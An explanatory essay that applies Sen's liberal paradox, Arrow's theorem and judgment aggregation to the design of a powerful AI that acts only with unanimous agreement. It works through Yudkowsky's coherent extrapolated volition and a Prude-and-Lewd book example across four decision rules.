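# Sen's liberal paradox and AI that acts only with everyone's agreement

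## Acting only when everyone agrees

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective decision. The economist Amartya Sen proved one of its best-known results, the liberal paradox, in 1970. If people may hold any preferences, no rule for ranking outcomes can always follow unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide one private matter for themselves. The result bears on the newer problem of what a very powerful AI should do for people who want different things.

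Suppose a machine could cure diseases, rebuild cities or rewrite the rules of an economy, and its mistakes would be as large as its successes. Its makers don't agree on whose values it should serve. One cautious design has the machine act only on what all the affected people want and do nothing where they disagree. For example, if everyone in a town wants to end a certain disease, the machine works on that, but if they disagree about whether to build the new hospital on the common, it doesn't build there.

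### Why unanimity appeals

Requiring everyone's agreement gives each person a veto, so the AI never overrides anyone. Under majority voting, 51 people could have the AI drain a pond where the other 49 swim.

Requiring unanimity also means the designers don't have to compare benefits across people, which nobody is sure how to do. Suppose the AI could move a flight path so that a thousand people save ten minutes a week and one person loses much of her sleep. To decide by adding up benefits, it would have to put the minutes and the sleep on a single scale. Economists call a number for how well an outcome suits a person a utility. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 work gave social choice theory its modern form, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Sen disagreed, and argued that a planner who ranks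 outcomes by welfare may be justified in using comparable measurements of it. The difficulty remains, though. *Aggregating extended preferences* considers the objection that theories equating well-being with satisfied preferences cannot make sense of such comparisons, and finds a new obstacle to one long-standing attempt to answer it.

Voting avoids measuring how much each person has at stake only by assuming that everyone has the same amount. If they do, majority rule produces the highest total utility. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, the highest total comes from weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result). Somebody then has to measure the stakes. Under unanimity, the machine needs only each person's preference between two outcomes.

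A rule that ranks one outcome above another only when every person does so never contradicts itself, but it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, so an AI that follows it will often have no basis for choosing. That may be tolerable when three friends are picking a restaurant, but among eight billion people, one dissenter is enough to leave any pair unranked.

Agreement can rest on error, too. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overrates his own chance of winning, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea. Anyone who wants an AI to act on agreement therefore has a reason to consider what people would ask for if they were better informed, not only what they ask for now.

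### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the best-known relative of the unanimity rule, proposes that a superintelligent machine start from what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Extrapolating that volition means using a model of Fred's mind to work out what he would choose without the mistake. The machine would do this for everybody and then act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

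Where people's wishes interfere with one another, the rule for what the AI should do is more complex than a veto. It depends on coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly about the wish or base it on a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree. A wish counts for less if it shows muddle, meaning that it contradicts itself, as when a man would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he did not get one. It also counts for less if it shows spread, meaning that nobody could predict which way it would go. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a muddled, minor preference held by 60 per cent.

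The scheme leans heavily towards restraint. Yudkowsky wanted disagreement to break coherence more easily than agreement builds it. He also wanted the machine to need less consensus to steer humanity away from a narrow set of futures than to steer it into one, so that it would be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and would "listen carefully for 'no'". Where it cannot predict what people would decide, it leaves their options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in an orderly way. If humanity's wishes fail to cohere at all, the designers may try a very small number of other plausible definitions of "want", such as extrapolating further. If those fail too, they should accept that there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense.

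In the same 2004 document, Yudkowsky partly took this back. He now saw his proposal as a first step, a way of asking humankind what kind of system it would like to have, and he feared that strict rules about coherence would lock in the programmers' first draft. He did not want the machine to "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules". So he reclassified the rules on coherence as features that a good future might have, and left open whether they belonged in the machine's initial instructions. This change counts against citing the document as support for requiring unanimous consent.

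A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is more explicit about conflict. (Arbital was a reference site that covered, among other things, how to make AI pursue the goals people intend.) It says the AI should ignore the areas where people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere. For example, the AI would stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, a standard example of an AI disaster, because nearly everyone would want that prevented, but it would stay out of their disagreements about pizza toppings. Staying out doesn't help in another of the page's examples, where two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind both would like. Failing that, it should look for one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, using a coin toss or something similar to decide who wins, even though the loser hasn't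 agreed to that juice.

Yudkowsky does not recommend coherent extrapolated volition as the target for anyone's first attempt at an AI this powerful. He thinks it is too complicated and that an AI with a limited task should come first.

### Gains for nearly everyone

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler urged his audience to plan for futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer. He argued that AI could make such futures possible by multiplying the resources there are to share.

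Suppose two parties each hold half a unit of goods. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other falls from 0.5 units to 0.15 and has every reason to fight. If the total instead grows a thousandfold and one party again takes 90 per cent, the other ends up with 100 units, two hundred times what it had before.

With so much more to share, a party now gains little by grabbing more than an even split. Drexler assumes for illustration that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth as much as the last. An even split takes each party from 0.5 units to 500, a gain in value of ln 1000, or about 6.9. Taking 900 units instead of 500 adds only ln 1.8, or about 0.6. Since taking more also risks conflict, Drexler concludes that a party does best to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others.

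Drexler offered this as a strategy for people and institutions, not as a decision rule for a machine. He had in mind unofficial diplomacy, draft agreements and contingency plans that governments could take up once rapid growth looked credible. Drexler's essay of the same title (2024) keeps the central claim that the prospect of much greater resources weakens the motives for greed and conflict, even when dividing them is a zero-sum game.

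Abundance helps less when people care about what others do. A reader commenting on the Arbital page makes a related argument against Yudkowsky, that many people have preferences about the world as well as their own lives, and that these preferences almost inevitably conflict because realising any of them takes resources. Some would conflict even if resources were plentiful. If one person wants to read a certain book and another wants nobody to read it, no amount of resources will satisfy both.

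### States, rankings and defaults

Social choice theory describes this sort of conflict in terms of how people rank *social states*. A social state is a full description of a possible situation, including each person's private circumstances. For example, two flatmates, Ana and Ben, can have the heating at 18 or 21 degrees, and Ana's bedroom walls can be white or blue. If everything else stays the same, there are four social states, such as "21 degrees, blue walls". Ben's ranking therefore covers the colour of Ana's walls, even if he never goes into her room.

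A *preference ranking* puts the social states in order from best to worst, with ties allowed. It must be complete, meaning the person can compare any two states, and transitive. For example, if Ben puts "18 and white" above "21 and white", and "21 and white" above "21 and blue", then he must put "18 and white" above "21 and blue". The ranking does not include how strongly Ben prefers one state to another, or why.

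Under the *Pareto principle*, if everyone strictly prefers one social state to another, the group's ranking must put the first above the second. Ana and Ben would both rather have the heating at 18 and save the money, whatever the colour of the walls, so any ranking for the flat must put "18 and white" above "21 and white". If even one person disagrees or is indifferent, the principle does not apply to that pair.

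A person is *decisive* over two social states if her preference between them determines their social ranking, whatever others prefer. Most people would want Ana to be decisive over two states that differ only in the colour of her bedroom. If she prefers blue, blue ranks higher for the flat as a whole, even if Ben loathes it.

The *default* is the state that holds if the AI does nothing. The presumption of innocence sets a similar default for juries, favouring acquittal unless enough jurors vote to convict. In the flat, if the heating may change only when both flatmates agree, the present setting is the default, and a flatmate who likes it can keep it by refusing any change. A default can be a bad state, such as a roof that keeps leaking because the flatmates cannot agree on a repair.

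The choice of default state can matter a great deal. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in a 2023 note on the Arbital page, crediting the point to Thomas Cederborg. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed settling conflicts between views by an imagined negotiation, and in his original version each party had a random chance of becoming dictator if the talks failed. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, failed talks are then worth at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than having nothing. The 1 per cent can therefore demand practically the whole future, and the others will agree, so the bargain is extortion even though everyone consents to it.

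### A neighbour's objection

Suppose Ruth asks the AI for a novel to read alone at home. Her neighbour Carl thinks the book is obscene and would prefer that she not read it, though he will never see or hear her reading it. The two social states differ only in whether Ruth reads the novel, and she and Carl rank them in opposite orders. Does Carl's preference mean that the AI does not have everyone's agreement?

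On a literal reading, Carl's ranking counts, and because it differs from Ruth's, the AI leaves the default in place and she goes without her book. The obvious reply is that Carl is not an affected person, because nothing happens to him. He may answer that living next door to someone who reads such a book affects him a good deal, and we can't tell from the two rankings whether he is right.

Coherent extrapolated volition would not give Carl an outright veto, but it gives Ruth no guarantee either. Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, raised nearly the same concern. He was uneasy that a majority of extrapolated volitions could coerce a minority, and he wanted people's sense of their own rights to have force "not over me, but over themselves". Yudkowsky declined to build that in. He argued that humankind could later move from a collective scheme to an individual one but not back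 again, and he did not trust himself to write the list of rights correctly. He guessed that the system's successor would have its own bill of rights. He might also have hoped that a better-informed Carl would lose interest in Ruth's bookshelf, though nothing in the definition of coherence ensures it.

If Ruth is decisive over her own reading, she gets the novel. Sen's theorem concerns the harder case in which a second person is decisive over a matter of his own, and the group must also follow every preference that all its members share.

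## Sen's theorem and its proof

Sen illustrated his theorem with two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that British publishers could not safely sell uncut until a jury acquitted Penguin Books of obscenity in 1960. Later writers call the men Prude and Lewd. There are three social states:

- a: Prude reads the book.
- b: Lewd reads the book.
- c: Nobody reads the book.

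Prude ranks them c, a, b. He would prefer that nobody read the book, but if somebody must, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd ranks them a, b, c. He would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more.

To find the group's ranking, we can compare the states two at a time. Both men prefer a to b, so by the Pareto principle a ranks above b. States b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads the book. That is Lewd's business, and he prefers to read it, so b ranks above c. States c and a differ only in whether Prude reads it, and he prefers not to, so c ranks above a. The group's ranking therefore runs in a circle, with a above b, b above c, and c above a.

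There is now an objection to every option. Under a, Prude has to read a book he would rather not read. Under c, Lewd goes without a book he wants to read, even though nobody else is reading it. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the result is b, which both think is worse than a.

Sen's (1970) *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* begins with the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. A majority might want your walls white when you want them pink, or insist that you sleep on your back. Requiring unanimity would prevent a majority from outvoting you, but it does not resolve the book example, because both men share the preference that completes the cycle.

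### The conditions

The theorem concerns rules that take in everybody's ranking and produce one ranking for the group. Write x >₁ y when person 1 strictly prefers x to y, and x > y when x ranks above y for the group. Following Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set of lecture slides named after Sen's paper, the conditions are these:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
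- *Weak Pareto principle*: if every person strictly prefers x to y, then x > y.
- *Minimal liberty*: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of different states. If person 1's pair is x and y, then x >₁ y gives x > y, and y >₁ x gives y > x.
- *A best option*: every finite set of states contains at least one state that the group ranks at least as high as each of the others.

Sen proved that no rule can meet all four.

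Sen made his conditions as weak as he could, because an impossibility result is stronger the less it assumes. Economists call this form of the Pareto principle "weak" because it doesn't apply if even one person is indifferent. Minimal liberty requires only that two people each have the right to decide between one pair of alternatives, and everyone else may have no rights at all. Most liberals would want everyone to have a private sphere with many choices.

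The contradiction requires at least two people with protected pairs. If only one person had a protected pair, the rule could copy her whole ranking. That would make her a dictator, but her ranking has no cycles, respects her own right, and agrees with every preference that all the members share.

### The proof in three cases

The proof has to show that, however the rule assigns the two protected pairs, it fails for some combination of rankings. One such combination is enough, because unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for every combination. We call the two people with rights person 1 and person 2, and suppose that everyone else has the same ranking as person 2. The two pairs can share both states, one state, or none.

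**Both states in common.** Each person is decisive over x and y. Let their rankings be:

- Person 1: x, y
- Person 2: y, x

By person 1's right, x > y, and by person 2's right, y > x. The group cannot rank each state above the other, so the rule fails without any help from the Pareto principle. This case has little to do with privacy, since it's hard to see how one matter could be the private business of two people separately. (Allan Gibbard later found that rights can conflict even when each person's right covers only her own affairs.)

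**One state in common.** Person 1 is decisive over x and y, and person 2 over x and z. Let their rankings be:

- Person 1: x, y, z
- Person 2: y, z, x

Person 1's right gives x > y. Everyone prefers y to z, so y > z. Person 2's right gives z > x. Each of the three states has another ranked above it, so none is best. This is the book example, with Prude as person 1, Lewd as person 2, and c, a and b as x, y and z.

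**No state in common.** Person 1 is decisive over x and y, and person 2 over z and w. Let their rankings be:

- Person 1: w, x, y, z
- Person 2: y, z, w, x

Everyone prefers w to x, so w > x. Person 1's right gives x > y. Everyone prefers y to z, so y > z. Person 2's right gives z > w, which completes the cycle w > x > y > z > w.

The four-state case looks contrived in letters, but ordinary tastes can produce it. Go back to the flatmates Ana and Ben, and suppose that this time both like a warm flat. Each is decisive over the colour of his or her own bedroom. The states are:

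| State | Heating | Ana's walls | Ben's walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 21 degrees | blue | white |
| x | 18 degrees | blue | white |
| y | 18 degrees | white | white |
| z | 21 degrees | blue | green |

Ana likes warmth and blue walls but can't bear green anywhere in the flat, so she ranks the states w, x, y, z from best to worst. Ben most wants to avoid Ana's blue walls, and after that he wants green walls for himself and a warm flat, so he ranks them y, z, w, x. Both prefer w to x because w is warmer. Ana's right ranks x above y because she prefers her walls blue, as in x, to white, as in y. Both prefer y, the cold flat with white walls, to z, the warm one with blue and green walls, Ana to avoid the green and Ben to avoid the blue. Ben's right ranks z above w because he prefers his walls green, as in z, to white, as in w. The social ranking is therefore a cycle, with w above x, x above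 y, y above z, and z above w.

Geist proves a stronger version in which each right works in only one direction. Lewd, for example, needs a right to read the book when he wants to, but not a right to refuse it. The proof is the same, because each case uses each right only once. The two rights must not, however, both raise the same state or both lower the same state. If both raised x, any circle through x could use only one of them. The other steps would all be unanimous preferences, so the person with that right would have to hold circular preferences, which the theorem assumes nobody does.

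### Where the circle comes from

Neither Prude nor Lewd has circular preferences, so it's odd that the group ends up with them. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, trace the problem to the information that the rule does not use. For the book, the rule uses the following:

| | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | a | not used | c |
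| Lewd | a | b | not used |
| Group | a | b | c |

Prude's view of b and c makes no difference, because Lewd is decisive there, and Lewd's view of c and a makes no difference either. The remaining entries are the same whether the two men have their actual rankings or both hold the circular preferences "a over b, b over c, c over a". If they did hold those, the group's circle would match the preferences they shared. Saari had proved earlier that one method can produce every example of Sen's theorem. It starts with people who all share the same circular preferences, assigns rights so that each person's view of at least one pair in the circle no longer counts, and then reverses those unused views to make each person's ranking transitive.

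Saari and Petron therefore want the rule to use more of each ranking. They count how many other states stand between two states in a person's ranking. Lewd puts b directly above c, while Prude puts c above b with a in between, so in this sense Prude objects more strongly than Lewd wants to read. They prove that circles disappear if nobody can exercise a right when someone else objects with at least one state in between. They also prove that in every circle each person objects this strongly to at least one choice that someone else makes. They read Sen's circles as describing a society in which people hurt one another through their choices.

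The diagnosis seems mathematically correct, but the remedy defeats much of the right's purpose. Lewd loses his say over his own reading because Prude dislikes it enough, even though making Lewd decisive means deliberately ignoring Prude's opinion. The measure of strength is also fragile because it depends on which states are listed. Adding a state in which Lewd reads only the first chapter could separate two states that were next to each other in someone's ranking, and so cancel a right even though nobody feels differently about the original options.

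### Why Sen's result is stronger than it looks

Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that, with at least three states, no rule can satisfy unrestricted domain and the Pareto principle, avoid a dictator, always produce a transitive group ranking, and satisfy *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Independence means that the group's ranking of two states depends only on how people rank those two. Many proposed ways around Arrow's theorem give up transitivity or independence, but Sen's theorem uses neither.

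Relaxing transitivity avoids Arrow's impossibility but not Sen's. Suppose a group ranks one state above another only when everyone does, and treats all other pairs as ties. In the book example, a ranks above b, while b ties with c and c ties with a. This is not transitive, because if a ranks above b and b ties with c, then a should rank above c. But it contains no cycle, and a and c are both best options. The rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. It still violates Lewd's right, because it treats b and c as a tie although he prefers b. Sen required only that every set of options have a best one, which allows many intransitive ties, and the impossibility still held.

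Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, a rule can use people's rankings of other options when it ranks a pair, for instance by awarding points for each place in a person's ranking. That extra information could help settle pairs that nothing else settles, but the book example has no such pairs, since the Pareto principle settles one and the two rights settle the others. A points system could break the circle only by overriding the Pareto principle or one of the rights.

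Comparing how much different people have at stake does not resolve the conflict either. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argued that such comparisons offer a way past Arrow's result but no satisfactory way past this one. Lewd has a claim to decide about his own reading because it is his, and he would keep that claim even if Prude cared more. Likewise, a unanimous preference counts because everyone shares it, however strongly each person feels.

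The group might avoid Sen's result by choosing without ranking the states, because the Pareto principle and minimal liberty, as stated above, concern only pairs of states. It could choose a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, as the two conditions require, and then choose a when all three are available. No ranking could explain those choices, but they break neither condition, because neither covers a choice among three. Geist calls this "cheating", understandably, since Prude's right to leave the book shut counts when the choice is between a and c but stops counting when b is also available.

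Restating the conditions in terms of choices closes the gap. If everyone prefers x to y, or if someone who is decisive between them does, the group must not choose y when x is available. When all three states are available, these conditions rule out every choice. The group may not choose b, because both men prefer a. It may not choose c, because Lewd prefers b and is decisive between b and c. It may not choose a, because Prude prefers c and is decisive between a and c.

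### Sen's moral and its limit

Sen concluded that "in a very basic sense liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle". Economists had tended to treat the principle as harmless, even as an expression of individual liberty, because it overrides nobody. He argued that when there are more than two options, the principle can have "deeply illiberal" consequences. Someone who takes the principle seriously therefore has trouble consistently holding even very mild liberal values, and may have to give up the principle to keep them.

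Sen also acknowledged that the conflict arises only with particular combinations of preferences, so it may not arise in every society. If Prude didn't care what Lewd read, or Lewd took no pleasure in Prude's discomfort, the two might not both prefer a to b, and then the circle would not form. The theorem doesn't show how often real preferences combine in this way. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices.

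In his Nobel lecture, published in 1999, Sen argued that each of the two claims has to be qualified by the importance of the other, and that a good resolution would consider which trade-offs between them people themselves endorse. That means asking Prude and Lewd about their political values as well as about the book. They might both prefer a to b and still think that nobody should have to read a novel to satisfy a preference like Lewd's. Sen gave no formula for setting these priorities, and people may disagree about them too.

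### From preferences to judgments

The same problem arises if an AI looks for common ground in what people believe, including what they believe to be good or right, instead of in what they want. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, generalised Sen's theorem from rankings to *judgments*, meaning the acceptance or rejection of propositions.

One of their examples is a committee that has to judge three propositions about the climate. Half its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold. The other half are experts on whether emissions above that threshold would lead to global warming. The committee lets each half settle the question it knows about, and it also accepts any judgment that all the members share. Their judgments are:

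| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are above it, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | true | false | false |
| Experts on the link | false | true | false |
| Committee | true | true | false |

Each half is consistent. The experts on emissions reject the middle proposition because, in the paper, an "if ... then" statement is false when its first part is true and its second part is false. The committee is inconsistent because it accepts that emissions are above the threshold and that this would bring warming, but denies that there will be warming.

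The general theorem has three conditions, which closely follow Sen's. First, people may hold any consistent and complete judgments, where complete means that they accept or reject every proposition on the agenda. Second, at least two people are each decisive on at least one proposition and its negation. Third, the group accepts whatever everyone accepts. Dietrich and List prove that no rule can meet these conditions and always produce consistent group judgments if the agenda is *connected*, and that some rule can if it is not.

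An agenda is connected when any two propositions on it constrain each other, either directly or in combination with other propositions. "Emissions are above the threshold" and "there will be warming" are logically independent, but a person who accepts that the first implies the second can't accept the first and reject the second. The theorem also holds for rights that belong to separate subgroups, like the two halves of the committee, even if a subgroup settles a question only when all its members agree.

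Sen's theorem is a special case because "state a is preferable to state b" is itself a proposition, and a circular ranking amounts to an inconsistent set of such propositions. Accepting one can mean wanting a chosen over b or believing that a is better. So an AI that collected only people's beliefs about which outcomes are better, not their wishes, would still run into the paradox if it gave at least two people each the final say on something.

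Letting the committee leave some questions open doesn't help either, because the rights and the unanimous judgment already force all three of its answers. It does help if the experts have only a veto, meaning that the committee may not accept a proposition in their field without them but need not accept it just because they do. The committee could then accept exactly what all its members accept and leave the rest undecided, which is always consistent. Dietrich and List show that the impossibility returns even with vetoes if the group has to take a position on every proposition.

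### What restores consistency

In an early version of the paper, Dietrich and List worked out when rights and unanimity can coexist. They illustrate the results with a variation on Sen's story in which Lewd and Prude each have a copy of the book. Lewd wants both of them to read it. Prude wants neither of them to read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it too, to know what Lewd has been exposed to. Both therefore accept "if Lewd reads, Prude reads". But each has the right to decide whether to read, so Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, which contradicts the one proposition they both accept.

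One empathetic person is enough to prevent this, where "empathetic" means adopting each other person's judgments on the matters that person has the right to decide. If Lewd accepted that Prude should not read, while still wanting to read himself, he would have to reject "if Lewd reads, Prude reads", and that judgment would no longer be unanimous. The group can then adopt all of the empathetic person's judgments, which are consistent, match every right-holder's decision, and include everything that all the members accept. This rule does not make the empathetic person a dictator, because someone else may be the empathetic one next time. When the rights belong to experts, the equivalent is a member who defers to the experts on their own subjects.

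Tolerance also avoids the conflict, and again one person is enough. A tolerant person makes no judgment about other people's private matters, and her remaining judgments must be consistent with whatever the others might decide about those matters. Lewd could still want to read his own copy, but he would have to stop accepting "if Lewd reads, Prude reads", because that statement and his wish to read together commit him to a view about Prude. The group then combines the tolerant person's judgments with each right-holder's judgments on his or her own matters. This works only if the rights cannot conflict with one another, and it requires dropping the assumption that everyone has a view on everything.

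The remaining way to avoid the conflict is to change the rights rather than people's views. If each person's protected matters have no logical connection to anyone else's, or to anything else the group has to judge, no conflict will arise whatever views people hold. Removing "if Lewd reads, Prude reads" from the agenda would have this effect. Dietrich and List compare the arrangement to each person living on a separate Robinson Crusoe island, and doubt that such islanders would have much to decide together.

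A group can't count on having an empathetic or tolerant member, so it may have to decide in advance whether rights or unanimous judgments give way when they conflict. On questions of fact, the group does better to follow either the experts in their own fields or the whole committee when it agrees, whichever is more likely to be right. That depends on how competent the members are and how independent their judgments are. There is no such test for questions about what people want, so the group has to decide how much individual liberty matters compared with acting on what everyone accepts.

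## What the theorem means for different unanimity rules

An AI that acts on people's agreement could follow either of two rules. Under the *requirement rule*, it may act only if everyone agrees, and otherwise it leaves the default in place. Under the *duty rule*, it must act whenever everyone agrees. A bank can follow both rules for a joint account. It must not pay out until both holders have signed, and it must pay out once they have.

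An AI can satisfy either rule while breaking the other. An AI that never acts satisfies the requirement rule but breaks the duty rule whenever everyone wants a change. An AI that carries out majority decisions satisfies the duty rule, because whatever everyone wants, a majority wants too, but it breaks the requirement rule whenever it overrides a minority.

An AI that does nothing when people disagree follows the requirement rule, but Sen's theorem concerns the duty rule, because that is what the Pareto principle demands. An AI violates this principle if it does nothing when it could bring about a state that everyone prefers to the current one. Salles and Zhang note in *Rights Revisited, and Limited* that the principle also excludes any rule whose results stay the same whatever people want, such as a fixed moral or religious code.

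There is a good case for the duty rule. Kenneth Arrow thought nobody could dispute the Pareto principle except perhaps on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Without a duty, an AI that could cure a disease might not do so, even if everyone wanted it to. Whoever controlled the AI would then decide which agreed improvements people got.

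### Four designs for one book

Sen's definitions concern rankings for a society, so applying his example to an AI goes beyond them. Suppose an AI controls the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and only Prude and Lewd are affected. As before, Prude ranks the states, from best to worst, c (nobody reads it), a (Prude reads it), b (Lewd reads it). Lewd ranks them a, b, c, so they agree only in preferring a to b.

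The AI could follow the requirement rule with or without the duty rule. Either version could also include a *private exemption*, a clause that lets each person alone decide matters in his or her private sphere. Here the exemption lets Prude decide between a and c, and Lewd between b and c. The four resulting designs work as follows:

| Design | If Prude is reading (a) | If Lewd is reading (b) | If nobody is reading (c) |
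|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement rule alone | stays at a | AI may move to a | stays at c |
| Requirement and duty rules | stays at a | AI must move to a | stays at c |
| Requirement rule with private exemption | Prude moves to c | AI may move to a | Lewd moves to b |
| Requirement and duty rules with private exemption | Prude moves to c | AI must move to a | Lewd moves to b |

### One objector is enough

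Under the requirement rule alone, if nobody is reading, Lewd can't have the book because Prude objects. If Prude is reading, he can't stop because Lewd objects. (We can imagine the AI reading the novel aloud to Prude through a speaker that only the AI can switch off.) The AI can only make the change from b (Lewd reads) to a (Prude reads).

This is a serious failure, but it isn't Sen's paradox, because there is no cycle. The AI makes only changes that everyone prefers, so it could return to a state it had left only if somebody's own preferences were circular. The failure also requires only one private choice and one objector. Carl's objection keeps Ruth from her novel even if he has no private matter of his own to decide, and even if the two of them have no shared preference like Prude and Lewd's.

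When many people are asked, at least one is almost certain to object. Suppose the AI asks 10,000 people about Ruth's novel, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005. Even with 693 people, the chance is slightly below one half. For Ruth to have an even chance with 10,000 people, each person would have to object to only about one request in 14,000.

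The assumption that people object independently matters a good deal. People who share a religion or read the same newspaper tend to object to the same things. If the 10,000 people fell into 1,000 groups of ten whose members always reacted alike, the chance that nobody objected would rise to about 0.37. The AI would still refuse most requests of this kind, even though each person would object to only one in a thousand.

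People may also object for reasons other than dislike. If Ruth would pay to read her novel, Carl can object even if he doesn't care what she reads, then offer to withdraw his objection for a fee. The estimate of 0.1 per cent leaves out everyone who might do this.

### Adding the duty rule

The duty rule changes only one entry in the table. If Lewd is reading, the AI must now give the book to Prude. If nobody is reading, Lewd still can't have it. The duty rule therefore doesn't help a person whose private choice someone else dislikes. It doesn't create a cycle either, because the AI still makes only changes that everyone prefers.

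A new difficulty arises when everyone prefers several states to the default. Suppose the heating in Ana and Ben's flat is set to 25 degrees. Ana would most like 21 degrees, then 18, while Ben would most like 18, then 21. Both think 25 is worst. The duty rule forbids the AI to leave the heating at 25, and the requirement rule allows it to choose either 21 or 18. Once it has chosen, the disappointed flatmate can't get the temperature changed, because the other will object. The AI's method of choosing between 21 and 18 therefore settles the question Ana and Ben disagree about.

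Ana may also have a reason to lie. If she expects the AI to choose 18, she can claim to like 18 even less than 25, and then 21 is the only change that both flatmates appear to accept. A different method of choosing might remove her reason to lie here, but no method does so in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the relevant theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. Under any rule that accepts all possible preferences, always picks a single winner, has at least three possible winners and has no dictator, someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences.

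### Exempting private matters

With a private exemption, Lewd gets the book. If nobody is reading it, he takes it. If Prude is reading it, Prude can put it down, and then Lewd can pick it up. Lewd then keeps reading, because he doesn't want to stop and Prude has no right to make him.

Voting theorists have terms for the change in Prude's position. A winning coalition is a group whose support is enough to carry a decision, and it is minimal if it needs every member to win. In *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025), a veto player belongs to every minimal winning coalition, and a null player belongs to none. Under the requirement rule, the only winning coalition is everybody, so Prude is a veto player on whether Lewd reads. Under the exemption, Lewd is a minimal winning coalition by himself, and Prude becomes a null player.

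Giving one person such power sounds alarming in general. *Limited Rights as Partial Veto and Sen's Impossibility Theorem* (Salles, 2008) quotes the economist Peter Hammond, who called it "local dictatorship" and thought it desirable if the "localities" are appropriate. He thought we should save our revulsion for dictatorships over matters that are not personal. We would still have to decide which matters are personal, which is hard.

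Without the duty rule, the AI can leave Lewd reading without breaking any rule, even though both men would rather have Prude read. Because they share that preference, the requirement rule also allows the AI to hand the book to Prude. But Prude would then put the book down and Lewd would pick it up again, so the change could last only if Prude bound himself in advance to keep reading.

This drawback may be acceptable in the case of the book, but it is harder to accept if the AI also ignores agreement about matters that are nobody's private business. If Ana and Ben both want a warmer flat and the colour of their walls stays the same, there is no obvious reason to leave them cold. A designer could keep a narrower duty rule that applies only to changes that leave everyone's private circumstances as they are. The AI would then have to turn up the heating but would not have to take the book from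 Lewd.

### The design that Sen's theorem rules out

If the AI follows both rules and there is also a private exemption, the book keeps changing hands forever. Suppose nobody is reading it. Lewd uses his exemption to take the book. Both men now prefer that Prude have it, so the AI must give it to Prude. Prude uses his exemption to put it down, which leaves nobody reading it, and the cycle repeats.

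Wherever the AI stopped, it would either deny one of the men his choice or fail to act on the preference they share.

*A Theorem on Preference Aggregation* (Barberà, 2003) derives Sen's theorem, Arrow's theorem and several others from a single theorem. Barberà interprets this theorem as a tension between deciding each pair of options separately and coordinating those decisions so that they don't contradict one another. In the book example, each of the three decisions is sensible by itself, but nobody is responsible for making them fit together.

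Sen's theorem applies to the endless movement once we translate rankings into moves, which Sen did not do. Let x rank above y whenever the duty rule requires the AI to move from y to x, or someone with an exemption would make that move. A state can then be a resting place only if no other state ranks above it, which is what Sen meant by a best option. By his theorem, if at least two people have exemptions and the AI must act on every unanimous preference, some combination of preferences leaves no resting place. The result does not depend on the requirement rule. Without it, the AI could do more when people disagree, but the three moves that form the cycle would remain.

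One might suspect that the cycle arises only because there is a single copy of the book, so that Lewd can't read while Prude does. Salles and Zhang find Sen's example ambiguous on this point and remove the ambiguity by letting each man read or not read, whatever the other does. There are now four states, which the men rank like this, from best to worst:

| Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|
| neither reads | both read |
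| only Prude reads | only Prude reads |
| only Lewd reads | only Lewd reads |
| both read | neither reads |

Giving everyone a copy of the book makes the rights cleaner but does not remove the conflict. Prude prefers not to read, whether or not Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read, whether or not Prude does. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads, but both men would prefer that only Prude read. Salles and Zhang find two cycles here instead of one. If the duty rule makes the AI bring about the state in which only Prude reads, Prude may stop before Lewd starts, or Lewd may start before Prude stops. Either order leads back to the state in which only Lewd reads, and the duty rule applies again.

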